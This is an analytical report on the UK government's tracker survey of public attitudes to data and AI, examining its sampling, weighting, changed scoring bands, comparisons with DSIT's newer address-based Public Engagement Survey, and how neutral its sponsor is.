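# The UK government's survey of public attitudes to data and AI as evidence in AI policy research

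## How the government survey works and what it has found

The Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey (the tracker) is a survey of UK adults that the UK government ran in four waves between 2021 and 2024. In each wave, more than four thousand people answered questions online about how organisations use personal data, whom they trust, and what they expect from artificial intelligence (AI). About two hundred other people, who barely use the internet, answered by telephone.

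Researchers who write about AI policy often cite the tracker. Many polls on AI come from groups with a stake in the answer, such as campaigners who want stricter laws or companies that sell the technology, and a government department looks neutral by comparison. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) report on the fourth wave, quotes a 2023 recommendation from the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for government figures. The watchdog called public surveys like the tracker valuable and wanted the government to maintain and improve them. Whether the tracker deserves this much trust depends a good deal on practical details, such as where the respondents came from.

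### Who ran it, and why

The tracker began at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a unit that the government set up in 2018 to lead its work on responsible uses of technology. When the CDEI announced the first results, it argued that without public trust, organisations lack the confidence to invest in data-driven products and citizens hold back from schemes that share their data. It wanted to learn what worried people so that it could design safeguards to address those worries, and it planned to repeat the survey to track how attitudes changed. It believed nobody else in the world was doing this. By 2023 the stated purpose had become a little more modest, and the CDEI's *The tide is changing* (2023) described the survey as a "temperature check" for policymakers, civil society and industry.

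The survey's focus has shifted from data towards AI. The first wave was mostly about data and reflected the pandemic, with respondents naming COVID-19 as one of the areas where data could do the most good. Chatbots built on large language models reached the public in late 2022, and the unit devoted much more of the third wave to AI. As a result, the trend line for awareness of AI starts only in 2022, and the one for chatbot use in 2023.

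The government body responsible for the tracker also kept changing. In February 2024 DSIT renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The renamed unit published the fourth wave on 16 December 2024 and still called the survey annual on the web page for DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI*. A month later the unit no longer existed, and its work was moving to other parts of DSIT, with the public attitudes staff joining the Digital Inclusion team, as it announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2025). The minister Ian Murray gave the same account in a parliamentary answer of October 2025, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2025).

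The government then abolished DSIT, announcing in a July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, that it would transfer the department's functions to others. Digital inclusion went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. The public attitudes staff may well have moved with it, but the government does not seem to have said who is now responsible for the survey.

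There appears to have been no fifth wave of the survey, and as of December 2026 there is no sign of a notice ending the series. The survey was annual but skipped 2025 and, so far, 2026, so it is probably fairest to call it dormant.

### How a wave was made

These are the four waves as DSIT lists them:

| Wave | Online fieldwork | Online interviews | Telephone interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 November to 20 December 2021 | 4,250 | 200 |
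| 2 | 27 June to 18 July 2022 | 4,320 | 200 |
| 3 | 11 to 23 August 2023 | 4,225 | 209 |
| 4 | July to 16 August 2024 | 4,947 | 200 |

(DSIT gives two different start dates for the online part of the fourth wave, 15 July and 25 July.)

Savanta, a market research company, carried out the third and fourth waves. It got its online respondents from Cint, a firm that supplies survey participants. They came from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer online surveys, usually for a small reward. Savanta filled its sample from these volunteers by quota, so the online respondents were not drawn at random from the population.

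Savanta set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region and socio-economic grade. A quota is a target number of respondents from a particular group, such as women, Scots or people under 35. Once enough people in a group have answered, the survey closes to the rest of that group. Socio-economic grade is a market research classification by occupation, which DSIT reports in two halves, ABC1 (roughly the middle class) and C2DE (roughly the working class). Savanta also set a joint quota on age and ethnicity, which guards against problems such as a sample where nearly all the Asian respondents are young.

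Even with quotas, no sample matches the population exactly, so Savanta counted some respondents more and others less until the sample agreed with official population figures on the same five traits. This technique is called rim weighting. The statistician adjusts everyone's weight until the ages match, then adjusts for region, which puts the ages slightly off again, and keeps cycling through the traits until they all match at once.

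In the fourth wave, Savanta interviewed extra people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland so that DSIT could report on each nation separately. Northern Ireland accounted for 530 of the 4,947 online interviews, or 11%, although only about 3% of UK adults live there. After weighting, those 530 people counted as 137, roughly a quarter of a person each, while the 491 Londoners counted as 656.

The survey includes telephone interviews because its online panel leaves out people who are not online. Interviewers called people from a supplier's list of names and numbers, and kept only those who met at least three of five conditions, such as not tending to use email or finding smartphones difficult. DSIT calls this group the "digitally disengaged" and weights them separately. It reports their answers alongside the main figures, which come from the online sample alone.

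The telephone sample is small, at two hundred people, and interviewers put some questions to only part of it. In 2024, fewer than a hundred telephone respondents rated each organisation on how it handles data. Large changes between years can therefore be due to chance. Among telephone respondents who remembered a news story about data, the share who remembered a positive one rose from 21% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, but the rise was not statistically significant by DSIT's test.

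For most questions, respondents agree or disagree with statements, tick items on a list, or type one word about AI. The online version also includes a 0 to 10 rating of AI's overall impact on society, and in 2024 it included an experiment in which people chose between data-sharing schemes.

### A second survey, built differently

By the end of 2025, DSIT was running another survey, the Public Engagement Survey, which covers internet access, digital skills, government websites and attitudes to science as well as AI. DSIT hired the research company Verian to conduct it. The first results, from DSIT (2026), came out on 16 July 2026, days before the government broke up the department.

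The survey uses a probability sample, which researchers draw at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, in this case the Royal Mail's file of postal addresses. Verian wrote to 83,694 addresses, enclosing logins for up to four people aged 16 or over, and sent reminders. Anyone could ask for a paper questionnaire, and some homes received one automatically, including addresses in the most deprived fifth and those where everyone was likely to be 65 or older.

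Between November 2025 and March 2026, 32,175 people responded to the survey, about one in nine of them on paper. Quality checks removed 1,477 responses, leaving 30,698. The survey sent letters to randomly selected addresses, whereas people volunteer to join a panel. Recipients still chose whether to take part, and DSIT estimates that 21% of adults at the sampled addresses did.

DSIT issued the results as official statistics, the label for government figures produced under the Code of Practice for Statistics. According to the release page (DSIT, 2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation oversees the work, and a few ministers and officials see the figures no more than 24 hours before publication. The release also names a statistician responsible for it. The fourth wave of the tracker came out under the heading "research and analysis" instead.

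DSIT did not describe the newer survey as a replacement for the tracker, although the two cover some of the same ground and the newer one appeared after tracker releases stopped. DSIT named the culture department's Participation Survey as the predecessor for the questions on digital skills and broadband.

### Awareness and use

In the tracker's online samples, the share of people who had heard of AI rose from 89% in 2022 to 95% in 2023 and 96% in 2024, so it cannot rise much further. The share who said they could explain the term at least partly rose faster, from 57% to 66% to 71%, but the survey did not test their explanations. In the 2024 wave, DSIT also found that 71% knew only a little or nothing about how data goes into training AI systems. Both answers can be honest, but they suggest that most people count a fairly basic understanding as being able to explain AI.

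Awareness also rose among the digitally disengaged, from 65% in 2022 to 85% in 2024. DSIT attributed this mainly to an increase in shallow knowledge. Between 2023 and 2024, the share who had heard of AI but could not explain it rose from 44% to 48%, and the share who could partially explain it rose from 28% to 34%. General awareness had reached 97% in the Public Engagement Survey by the winter of 2025–26, but knowledge varied widely by age, with 84% of 16 to 19 year olds saying they knew "a lot" or "a fair amount" about AI, compared with 9% of people aged 85 or over.

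In the tracker, the share of online respondents who used chatbots at least monthly in their personal lives rose from 34% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. The share who did so for work rose from 24% to 28%. In 2024, 60% had used a chatbot at least once in the previous three months, for either purpose.

More than a year later, the Public Engagement Survey found that 56% of adults had used AI that produces text or speech on request, such as ChatGPT, in the previous three months. This is lower than the tracker's figure, but use is unlikely to have fallen. A likelier explanation is that people who join online panels use chatbots more than people who don't. Weekly use seems to have risen. In 2024, 23% of the tracker's online sample used a chatbot every week. In the newer survey, 59% of adults had used some form of generative AI, and three quarters of the users who answered online used it weekly, which works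 out at more than 40% of all adults. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the newer survey's definition of generative AI includes image tools and some workplace systems.

Use of generative AI in 2025–26 varied sharply by age and education. At least three quarters of adults under 45 had used it in the previous three months. So had 75% of people with degrees, compared with 19% of people with no qualifications.

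### Trust

DSIT asked people how far they generally trust various organisations to act in their best interest. The National Health Service (NHS) was the most trusted, with 89% in the first two waves and 85% in 2023 and 2024. Academic researchers came next in 2024, with 76%. Social media companies were the least trusted, with 33%, which had barely changed since 2022.

Trust in the government was not much higher, although it rose from 31% in 2023 to 38% in 2024. The rise is weak evidence about attitudes to AI. The 2024 fieldwork began within weeks of a general election that changed the party in power, and answers to such a broad question are bound to reflect how people feel about a new government.

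In 2024, telephone respondents trusted every organisation on the list less than online respondents did. Four in five trusted the NHS, but only 22% trusted the government and 6% trusted social media companies. Trust in academic researchers was 42%, compared with 76% among online respondents.

People's trust in an organisation does not always match their trust in how it handles data. Between 2023 and 2024, overall trust in the NHS stayed the same, but the share of online respondents who trusted it to use data to improve products or services fell from 78% to 73%. When DSIT asked in 2025–26 who could keep personal data safe, banks (75%) and the NHS (73%) scored about the same, followed by government departments (60%) and social media companies (18%).

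### Hopes, fears and "scary"

People's opinions of AI vary by subject. In 2024, 52% of online respondents expected it to have a positive effect on healthcare, similar to 51% in 2023 but down from 57% in 2022. They were more pessimistic about jobs, with 40% expecting a negative effect on opportunities for people like themselves and their families, compared with 43% in 2023. 44% thought AI would make online news and information less trustworthy, a subject DSIT added in 2024.

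The most popular use that year was monitoring climate change, another new entry, at 54%. The wording probably helped, because DSIT gave analysing carbon emissions and watching for deforestation as examples. Respondents were judging a specific, benign task, whereas "job opportunities" left them to imagine bad outcomes.

The survey's most quotable finding comes from a question asking people for one word to describe how they feel about AI. In 2024, 3,225 people gave a usable answer. The most common was "scary" (444), followed by "worried" (289), "unsure" (159) and "concerned" (151). Of the twelve most common words, only "good" (116) was plainly positive. By DSIT's counts, "scary" rose from about 9% of answers in 2022 to 12% in 2023 and 14% in 2024. Mentions of "robot" fell from 228 to 103 over the same period, perhaps because people now had actual chatbots to think about.

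Fear grew, but six people in seven wrote something other than "scary", and some of those who did write it were optimistic about AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's third-wave report, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, splits the 2023 answers by the effect people expected AI to have on society. Among the optimists, 53 wrote "scary", more than wrote "interest" (42) or "excited" (31). Among the pessimists, "scary" was by far the most common word, with 140 mentions compared with 62 for "worry".

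In the 2023 wave, people could also choose up to three possible risks from a list. The most common choice was job losses (45%), followed by a decline in human creativity and problem-solving (35%) and humans losing control of AI (34%). Only 14% chose biased AI that leads to unfair outcomes.

In the Public Engagement Survey of 2025–26, DSIT told people to mark every concern that applied rather than limiting them to three. This by itself raises the percentages, so the 63% figure for job losses is not enough to show a surge in job fears. The most common concern was inaccurate information (74%), ahead of privacy and security (69%) and the spread of false or misleading information (64%). Deliberately misleading images or videos concerned 62%, and harm to people's ability to think creatively or critically concerned 57%.

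Respondents could also choose any number of benefits from a matching list, but they chose fewer benefits than concerns. The most common choice was easier access to information or advice (47%), followed by freeing up people's time (45%) and more efficient workplaces (40%). While 11% saw no benefit to society, only 3% had no concerns. The top choice of benefit varied with age. Adults aged 25 to 54 most often chose saving time, those aged 65 to 74 chose help with tackling crime, and those aged 75 to 84 chose better diagnosis and treatment. Among people aged 85 and over, the most common answer was "don't know".

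## Whether the figures represent the public and can be compared over time

In the tracker's broadest question about AI, people rate its overall impact on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The last two reports appear to show that optimism tripled in a year. In August 2023, DSIT counted 14% of online respondents as positive, 25% as negative and 58% as neutral. A year later, it counted 43% as positive, 33% as negative and 20% as neutral.

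Most, and possibly all, of that change comes from how DSIT grouped the scores. In 2023 it counted scores of 8 or more as positive, 4 to 7 as neutral, and 0 to 3 as negative. In 2024 it counted scores of 6 or more as positive, 5 as neutral, and 4 or less as negative. DSIT disclosed this in a footnote, calling the bands "slightly adjusted".

### The effect of the new bands

The change to the bands matters more than "slightly" suggests. If answers were spread evenly across the eleven scores, 27% would be positive (three scores) and 36% negative (four scores) on the 2023 bands. On the 2024 bands, 45% would be positive and 45% negative (five scores each). The positive share would rise by 18 points without anyone changing their mind. The effect on real answers is probably larger, because they tend to bunch in the middle of a scale, where DSIT moved the boundaries.

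It could even account for the whole difference between the two years. Suppose that 25% of people chose a score from 0 to 3, 8% chose 4, 20% chose 5, 29% chose 6 or 7, and 14% chose 8 or higher, with the remaining 4% unsure. These shares are invented, but they reproduce both sets of published results to within a point:

| Answers | Bands | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 2023 | 27% | 36% | 36% |
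| Spread evenly | 2024 | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| Invented shares | 2023 | 14% | 57% | 25% |
| Invented shares | 2024 | 43% | 20% | 33% |
| Published result for 2023 | 2023 | 14% | 58% | 25% |
| Published result for 2024 | 2024 | 43% | 20% | 33% |

One report could therefore have shown a clear lead for the pessimists and the next a clear lead for the optimists even if public opinion had not changed. Opinion may still have changed. The 58% whom DSIT called neutral in 2023 could have given any score from 4 to 7, so the share scoring AI at 6 or more that year could have been as low as 14% or as high as 72%. The headline figures are compatible with a large rise, a large fall or no change in that share.

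The 2022 telephone survey provides a real example of the same answers counted on both sets of bands. In the third-wave report, DSIT put 3% of these respondents in the negative band and 68% in the neutral one, which leaves at most 29% who were positive. In the fourth-wave report, DSIT gives their positive share as 64%. These percentages total 135%, so the 64% must be a recount on the new bands. The recount also reverses the trend for telephone respondents, whose optimism on the new bands fell from 64% in 2022 to 43% in 2024.

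DSIT's 2024 report has no such recount for the online sample, but one could be done, because DSIT has published the raw answers from the third wave and offers the raw data from the fourth on request. Anyone who wants to quote a trend from 2023 to 2024 should first count both years on the same bands and check who answered. DSIT put the 2023 question only to people who had heard of AI, 4,008 of the 4,225 online respondents, but describes the 2024 results as covering everyone. This difference probably changes the results by a percentage point or so at most.

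In the meantime, the safest trend to use is the one from 2022 to 2023, when the negative share, measured on the same bands, rose from 20% to 25%. For 2023 to 2024, the best evidence comes from the narrower questions that DSIT did not change. The share expecting AI to be good for education rose from 39% to 41%, expectations for healthcare changed by one point, and pessimism about jobs fell by three points. These results suggest that opinion hardly changed and, if anything, became slightly more positive.

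The new bands are arguably better. The old ones were lopsided, because a score of 3, two points below the middle, counted as negative, while a score of 7, two points above it, counted as neutral. But the switch affected press coverage of the survey. UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* reported that over half the public had no leaning either way. A year later, Trendall's *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (2024) described opinion as split. Both were fair accounts of what DSIT had published. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's graphic summary of the results, *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4*, shows the new ranges beside the percentages but doesn't mention that they are new.

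The Public Engagement Survey doesn't extend the series either, because DSIT used a scale from 1 to 10 for it. In 2025–26, 58% of adults gave a score between 4 and 7, the same percentage as in the 2023 tracker. The match isn't good evidence that attitudes were stable, because those scores make up four of the ten options in the survey and four of the eleven in the tracker. A scale from 1 to 10 also has no middle number. The most common answer was 5, chosen by 20%, and many of those people may have meant "neutral" without noticing that 5 is in the lower half. At the extremes, people leaned negative, with 8% choosing the lowest score and 2% the highest.

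### Smaller breaks in the series

In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wrote that its method had stayed consistent across the first three waves so that people could compare them year on year. That is true of many questions, including those on awareness of AI, but DSIT's technical notes contain a fair number of exceptions.

Some of these changes are to the wording of questions. For the third wave, the Centre added examples of specific regulators to its questions about trust. The share of people who trusted regulators to use data for society's benefit then rose from 51% to 56%, and DSIT acknowledged that the examples may have contributed to the rise. In 2024, DSIT reworded the item about AI and crime and warned readers not to compare the result with the previous year's.

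Adding options to a question also makes its results harder to compare over time. In 2024 DSIT added two items to its list of AI risks, the use of personal data without consent and energy demand. If respondents could still choose only three risks, as in 2023, the new items could draw choices away from the old ones, so a fall in the share choosing job losses wouldn't show that people had stopped worrying about their jobs.

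In the 2023 report, DSIT's table of the online sample also shows people of mixed ethnicity rising from 4% of interviews to 8% after weighting, while Asian respondents fall from 9% to 3% and black respondents from 5% to 2%. If this is right, each Asian respondent's answers counted as little more than a third of one response. That would be a serious mistake, because Asian and black respondents were more optimistic about AI than white ones. But the 2024 table has the same three percentages in a more believable order, with 8% Asian, 3% black and 2% mixed. Most likely, somebody typed the 2023 rows in the wrong order and the weights themselves were fine.

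### Two government surveys, different answers

The Public Engagement Survey offers a rough check on how well the tracker represents the public, because DSIT asked people at randomly chosen addresses a few similar questions.

| Question | Tracker, online sample, 2024 | Public Engagement Survey, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that collecting and analysing data is good for society | 44% | 64% |
| Trust government to keep data safe | 48% | 60% |
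| Used AI that generates text in the last three months | 60% | 56% |

The tracker's opt-in panel may explain some of this, but the surveys also differ in other ways, which matter more for some rows than for others.

The question about data and society allows the closest comparison, because its wording is almost identical in the two surveys. The 20-point gap is hard to explain by differences in age range or timing. The Public Engagement Survey includes 16 and 17 year olds and the tracker does not, but they make up only about 3% of people aged 16 or over, so they could not shift the result by more than a point or two. Agreement in the tracker rose only from 40% in the first two waves to 44% in the last two, so a 20-point rise in a year and a half would not fit that trend.

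Context may explain part of the difference. In the tracker, the statement belongs to a list that also covers whether people control their own data and whether organisations face consequences for misusing it. People who have just been thinking about misuse may be less positive about data in general. In the newer survey, DSIT asked for an "overall" view in a section about science and technology. But context seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since only 8% of people disagreed in the newer survey, compared with 20% in DSIT's figures for the 2023 wave of the tracker. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in who took part.

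For trust in government, the difference in wording is a more serious alternative explanation. The tracker asks about "the Government", which many people will take to mean the prime minister and the party in power. The newer survey asks about government departments, which is more likely to make people think of the tax office or the passport office. Some people who would never trust the governing party would trust those offices with their address. How much of the 12-point difference this explains is unknown.

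The two surveys' figures for AI use differ mostly because they cover different populations. The tracker's 60% is a share of people who are online, while the Public Engagement Survey's 56% is a share of all adults, 5% of whom had not used the internet in the previous three months. If none of those people used AI, the figure among internet users was about 59%, which still shows no growth since 2024. The tracker's panel is probably keen on chatbots, which may have inflated its figure. The word "chatbot" may also have inflated it, because some respondents could have counted the automated help windows on shopping and banking websites, even though DSIT first gave them a short description of large language models.

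### Volunteers and random addresses

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) has already been through a similar change with its tracker of attitudes to energy. Interviewers carried out the early waves face to face. Waves 33 to 37 used an online panel, and in autumn 2021 the survey switched to sampling addresses at random, as the Public Engagement Survey does. The panel was in effect a stopgap, most likely used because the pandemic had stopped home interviews.

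DESNZ tells readers not to compare the new results directly with either of the older series. It distinguishes selection effects, which come from how a survey finds its respondents, from measurement effects, which come from people answering differently on a screen, on paper or to an interviewer. It tried to reduce the selection effects between its surveys but still didn't consider the results comparable. By that standard, a difference between the tracker's last figures and the Public Engagement Survey's first ones shouldn't be read as a trend.

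Weighting can give a panel the right share of 70-year-olds, but they will still be people who signed up to answer surveys online. If they think about technology differently from other people of their age, region and class, the weighted figures will be wrong by an unknown amount.

But the random-address survey has its own selection problem, because only 25% of the households DSIT wrote to returned at least one completed questionnaire. People who respond to a letter from a government department are probably more interested in public affairs, and more favourable to government, than people who don't. That would raise measured trust in government and perhaps measured approval of data collection, the two results that are higher in the newer survey.

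The answers about social media companies fit this suspicion. In the newer survey, 18% of adults trusted these companies to keep personal data safe. In the 2024 tracker, the companies' trust scores among online respondents were 30% or more for every use of data that DSIT asked about. The newer survey's respondents therefore trusted government more and social media less than the tracker's online respondents did. This is roughly what one would expect if the newer survey drew in people who answer official letters and the tracker drew in people who spend a lot of time online.

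The Public Engagement Survey is still the better source for estimating how many adults do or think something. DSIT knows which addresses it picked and how many of them replied, so it can measure non-response and look for patterns in it, whereas an opt-in panel has no list of the people who never joined. For any question that touches on government, though, a margin of several percentage points either way seems prudent.

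Panels also offer a small reward for each completed survey, which gives people a reason to rush, lie about who they are to qualify, or let a language model fill in the answers. DSIT's report on the fourth wave doesn't include a count of suspect responses. Sampling random addresses doesn't fully prevent the problem, since DSIT had to remove some responses from the Public Engagement Survey too.

Careless answers are unlikely to explain the big gaps, however. Suppose 5% of a panel clicked at random on a question with five possible answers, two of which count as agreement. A true figure of 64% would come out as 63%. To lower it to 44%, more than four fifths of the panel would have to click at random. Random clicking distorts figures for rare answers much more. If 5% of people answer a yes-or-no question at random, something that 1% of the public really does will appear to be done by more than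 3%. The effect of automated answers is harder to estimate, because a language model doesn't choose at random and could favour the same answer thousands of times.

The tracker measures changes over time more reliably than levels. If monthly chatbot use is always, say, ten percentage points higher among panel members than among everyone else, that gap cancels out when one year's figure is subtracted from another's. The growth in monthly chatbot use between 2023 and 2024 is therefore more believable than the exact percentage in either year. This depends on the panel attracting the same sort of people each time and the questions staying the same.

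### Margins of error and telephone answers

The usual margin of error covers only the chance variation from random sampling. At the 95% level, for a percentage *p* (written as a fraction) from a random sample of *n* people, it is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a result near 50% among the 4,947 online respondents in 2024, this gives about 1.4 points either way. Weighting down the extra interviews in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland raises it to about 1.5 points. Strictly, the formula doesn't apply to volunteers. The margin is also much smaller than the 20-point gap between two government surveys on almost the same question.

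Sampling error alone is a serious problem for the telephone results. DSIT reports that in 2024, 43% of telephone respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 51% expected a negative effect on themselves, both from a base of 77 people. Even if those 77 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so the true value behind the 43% could be anywhere from 32% to 54%. It is also unclear why the base is 77. DSIT describes it as all the telephone respondents who had heard of AI, but 85% of the 200 had heard of it, which would make 170. Perhaps only some of them were asked the question, or perhaps the number is a misprint. With 170 people, the margin would still be more than 7 points.

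DSIT did not always ask the telephone and online samples for the same kind of answer, which is a bigger problem for comparing them than their size. In 2024, 93% of telephone respondents saw the sale of personal data for profit as a risk, compared with 54% online. For poor security, the figures were 92% and 57%. DSIT concluded that the digitally disengaged were more likely to see each item as a risk, "often to a very large extent".

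The question format could account for nearly all of this. DSIT says elsewhere in the report that the online 54% are people who named the sale of data among the three greatest risks. If everyone can pick at most three items, the percentages for the whole list cannot add up to more than 300. The six telephone figures add up to 523, so those respondents must have judged the items one by one. Someone worried about all six risks would say yes six times on the telephone but would have to leave out at least three of them online. The environmental effect of data processing scored 70% by telephone and 12% online, but this gap is not good evidence that people who barely use the internet are six times as worried about data centres.

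Talking to an interviewer may have raised the telephone figures further, since some people tend to agree with whatever they hear, which survey researchers call acquiescence. This may also partly explain why 56% of telephone respondents agreed that data collection is good for society, compared with 44% online. DSIT advises caution in comparing the two samples. On data risks, little beyond the order of the answers is consistent across the two samples. Both groups ranked theft and sale of their data first and were much less concerned about the environment.

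## What it means to call a survey neutral

People who call a survey neutral can mean at least four things: that its sponsor has no stake in the answers, that the choice of topics favours no side, that the wording doesn't push people towards an answer, or that the sponsor publishes the results and describes them fairly whatever they are. The tracker's sponsor has an obvious stake, and the choice of topics reflects it, but the wording is mostly mild and the sponsor's record on publication is fairly good.

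Knowing a sponsor's interests isn't enough to judge whether a survey is accurate. DSIT sponsored both the tracker and the Public Engagement Survey and asked almost the same question about data and society in each, but agreement differed by 20 points. At least one of those figures is probably quite inaccurate, and we can't identify which from DSIT's motives. A sponsor with an interest in the results can also fund good research. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants faster AI adoption, surveyed 3,727 adults in 2025 for *What the UK Thinks About AI*. It used a panel that the research company Ipsos recruits from randomly chosen addresses, which is a better way to find respondents than the tracker's opt-in panel.

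### DSIT's interest in the answers

DSIT promoted the use of AI and the sharing of data, and presented the survey as part of that work. Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, wrote in the foreword to DSIT's 2024 report that the full benefits of data and AI depend on public trust. She linked the findings to a newly proposed Data Bill and to the National Data Library, a plan to make public sector data easier to use. She wanted the library to "earn trust". In its report on the second wave, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had called low public trust a barrier to innovation.

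The Tony Blair Institute reasons in much the same way. It calls improving public attitudes urgent because the government will struggle to carry out its AI plans without public support. Anyone who discounts the institute's poll because of the institute's aims should also discount DSIT's survey a little.

It is less obvious which way DSIT's interest would bias the results. A department that wants people to trust a new data scheme needs to know how much they distrust it, or it will design the wrong safeguards. A campaign group usually commissions a poll to persuade others, so a disappointing result is of little use to it. Ministers would also rather announce that trust is rising, but their officials can use bad news. This is probably the best reason to trust the tracker more than a typical campaign poll, and it holds even if DSIT cares what the results are.

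### The data-sharing experiment

DSIT's choice of questions shows its interest more clearly. In 2024 it ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features so that researchers can work out which features matter to them. Each online respondent saw six pairs of imaginary data-sharing schemes and picked one from each pair. Each scheme had an organisation sharing personal data, another receiving it, a purpose and a safeguard. Seven organisations, four purposes and five safeguards made 840 possible schemes. DSIT told half the respondents that all the data would be anonymised and the other half that its users could identify individuals.

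From these choices, DSIT estimated how often people would pick a scheme with a given feature, where 50% means the feature makes no difference. When the data was anonymised, schemes scored 75.5% if the NHS received it and 29.3% if big technology companies did. Every purpose and safeguard scored within about three points of 50%. DSIT concluded that the two organisations accounted for over 70% of people's choices, compared with 15% for the safeguard and 12% for the purpose.

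Respondents could not refuse both schemes, and DSIT acknowledges that those who liked neither had to pick the "least bad" one. Someone who opposes all data sharing therefore made six choices that look just like an enthusiast's. The NHS could have scored 75.5% even if every respondent had wanted to reject every scheme, so the score doesn't mean that three quarters of people would let it have their data. Forcing a choice is a legitimate way to learn what people would trade off, but DSIT could have followed each pair by asking whether the respondent would accept the chosen scheme. Without that question, the results can help the government design a data-sharing scheme but don't show whether the public wants one.

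DSIT's conclusion about anonymity has the same weakness, and it may be the report's most misleading finding for a government planning a National Data Library. Because the two halves of the sample gave similar results, DSIT suggested that people's comfort with data sharing depends more on who has the data than on whether it is anonymous. But no respondent chose between an anonymised scheme and an identifiable one. The method also centres the scores on 50% in each half, so the average for the seven organisations sharing data is 49.9% in both. If identifiable data had put everyone off every scheme equally, the scores would have been the same.

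Even the 70% figure depends on which options DSIT offered. In this kind of analysis, a feature's importance normally reflects the gap between its most and least popular options. DSIT's list of organisations included the very popular NHS and the very unpopular technology companies. Without those two, the gap between the best and worst recipients of anonymised data shrinks from 46 points to 15. The purposes were vague, such as helping an organisation "measure the quality of their work", and DSIT accepts that people might have responded differently to more specific ones. In a 2023 experiment about uses of AI, DSIT described concrete tasks such as detecting cancer and marking homework, and the task accounted for more than 60% of people's choices. That experiment didn't vary the organisation. Neither result shows whether people in general care more about who uses their data or why.

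### The statistics regulator's advice

The experiment was DSIT's response to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which had advised maintaining the tracker. That advice, in the *Executive Summary* of a 2023 report on sharing and linking government data, is the closest thing the survey has to an official endorsement. The regulator suggested improving such surveys by, for example, covering data linking, which means matching records about the same person from different sources. It did not assess the tracker's sample or its questions about AI.

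The regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, also describes itself as "an advocate and a champion" for data sharing, provided it is secure and keeps the public's trust. In the first chapter of its 2023 report, it gives public engagement two purposes, to find out how much the public backs a data project and potentially to increase that backing. The follow-up, *Data Sharing and Linkage for the Public Good* (2024), repeated the advice on surveys and urged public bodies to "publish and amplify" positive stories about data sharing.

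A regulator that favours secure data sharing asked for more evidence about it, and a department that also favours it produced an experiment on how to do it. Neither had much reason to ask whether the public would prefer not to have data shared, even if everyone acted in good faith.

### Wording and "carefully manage"

Most of the wording is mild. When DSIT asked about the risks of AI in 2023, it began the question with "Some people have suggested" and added "if any", so that people could say there were none. In the Public Engagement Survey, DSIT offered thirteen benefits of AI and thirteen concerns.

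The tracker's statements about data are less balanced. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit charted six of them in 2024, and agreeing with any of them, such as "I have control over who uses my data and how", means taking a favourable view of how organisations use data. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, would raise approval on all six. Survey designers often guard against this by wording some statements so that agreement is unfavourable. The effect is probably similar each year, so it matters more for the levels of approval than for the trends.

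The wording of the newer survey leans towards regulation instead. DSIT found that 80% of adults agreed that legislation is needed to make AI systems safer, 78% to improve transparency about how companies develop them, 71% to reduce bias and 71% to prevent AI from replacing jobs. Each item links legislation to a goal that few people would oppose, and none includes a drawback. A campaign for stricter laws might have written the same question, so leading questions evidently don't always favour the answer the sponsor would want.

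Another question about the role of government is hard to interpret. Since 2022, the tracker has asked people to choose up to three areas that governments should "carefully manage" so that AI does not lead to bad outcomes for users. In 2024, 29% chose healthcare, 26% the military and 25% banks and finance. DSIT reported these answers under the heading "Areas for AI regulation", and in its 2023 report it had said the question was about what governments should "carefully regulate".

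Managing AI need not mean regulating it. In the armed forces and most hospitals, which the government runs, it could simply mean buying AI carefully and training staff to use it. People could also pick only three areas, so their answers rank the areas against one another and are weak evidence of how much regulation people want overall. DSIT nevertheless treated falls since 2022 in the figures for healthcare, the police and social care as a possible sign of growing confidence in how AI is governed there. But people may just have become more worried about banks and self-driving cars. The figures for both rose over the same period, and choosing them would have left people with fewer picks for other areas.

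### Missing topics

In the 2023 tracker, 34% of respondents chose loss of control as one of the greatest risks of AI, and DSIT included it among the top three risks in that year's graphic summary. DSIT asked the question again in 2024, but neither its report nor its graphic summary gives the results. They should be in the data tables that DSIT published alongside the report. The report and summary also leave out the results for job losses, the most common choice in 2023, so DSIT doesn't seem to have singled out fears about control.

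The 2024 report mentions existential risk only in an analysis of posts on the social media site X. DSIT collected 3,539 posts from news organisations and 9,121 from a wider search, and one researcher sorted the news posts and a third of the others into themes. DSIT wrote that news accounts often presented the risks of AI sensationally, and it mentioned posts about loss of control and threats to the world. Someone reading only this report could easily conclude that such fears are confined to the media, although a third of the survey's respondents had chosen loss of control a year earlier.

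The Public Engagement Survey's list of concerns includes "AI evolving to the point that it cannot be controlled". DSIT gives percentages in its commentary for only the six most common concerns, and this isn't one of them, so readers have to look up its percentage in the tables.

Neither survey seems to have asked about human extinction, or about pausing or stopping the development of AI. The newer survey's paper questionnaire contains no such question, and DSIT's reports on the last two waves of the tracker include no results on these subjects. Researchers who want figures on them have to look elsewhere, often to organisations with strong views about them.

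Every survey has to leave things out, and some sponsors explain what guided their choice. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, states in the subtitle of its survey *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) that the design reflects "a lens of equity and inclusion". DSIT doesn't state its own perspective, but it mostly takes for granted that AI and data sharing will go ahead, and asks what would make people trust them.

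### Publication and disclosure

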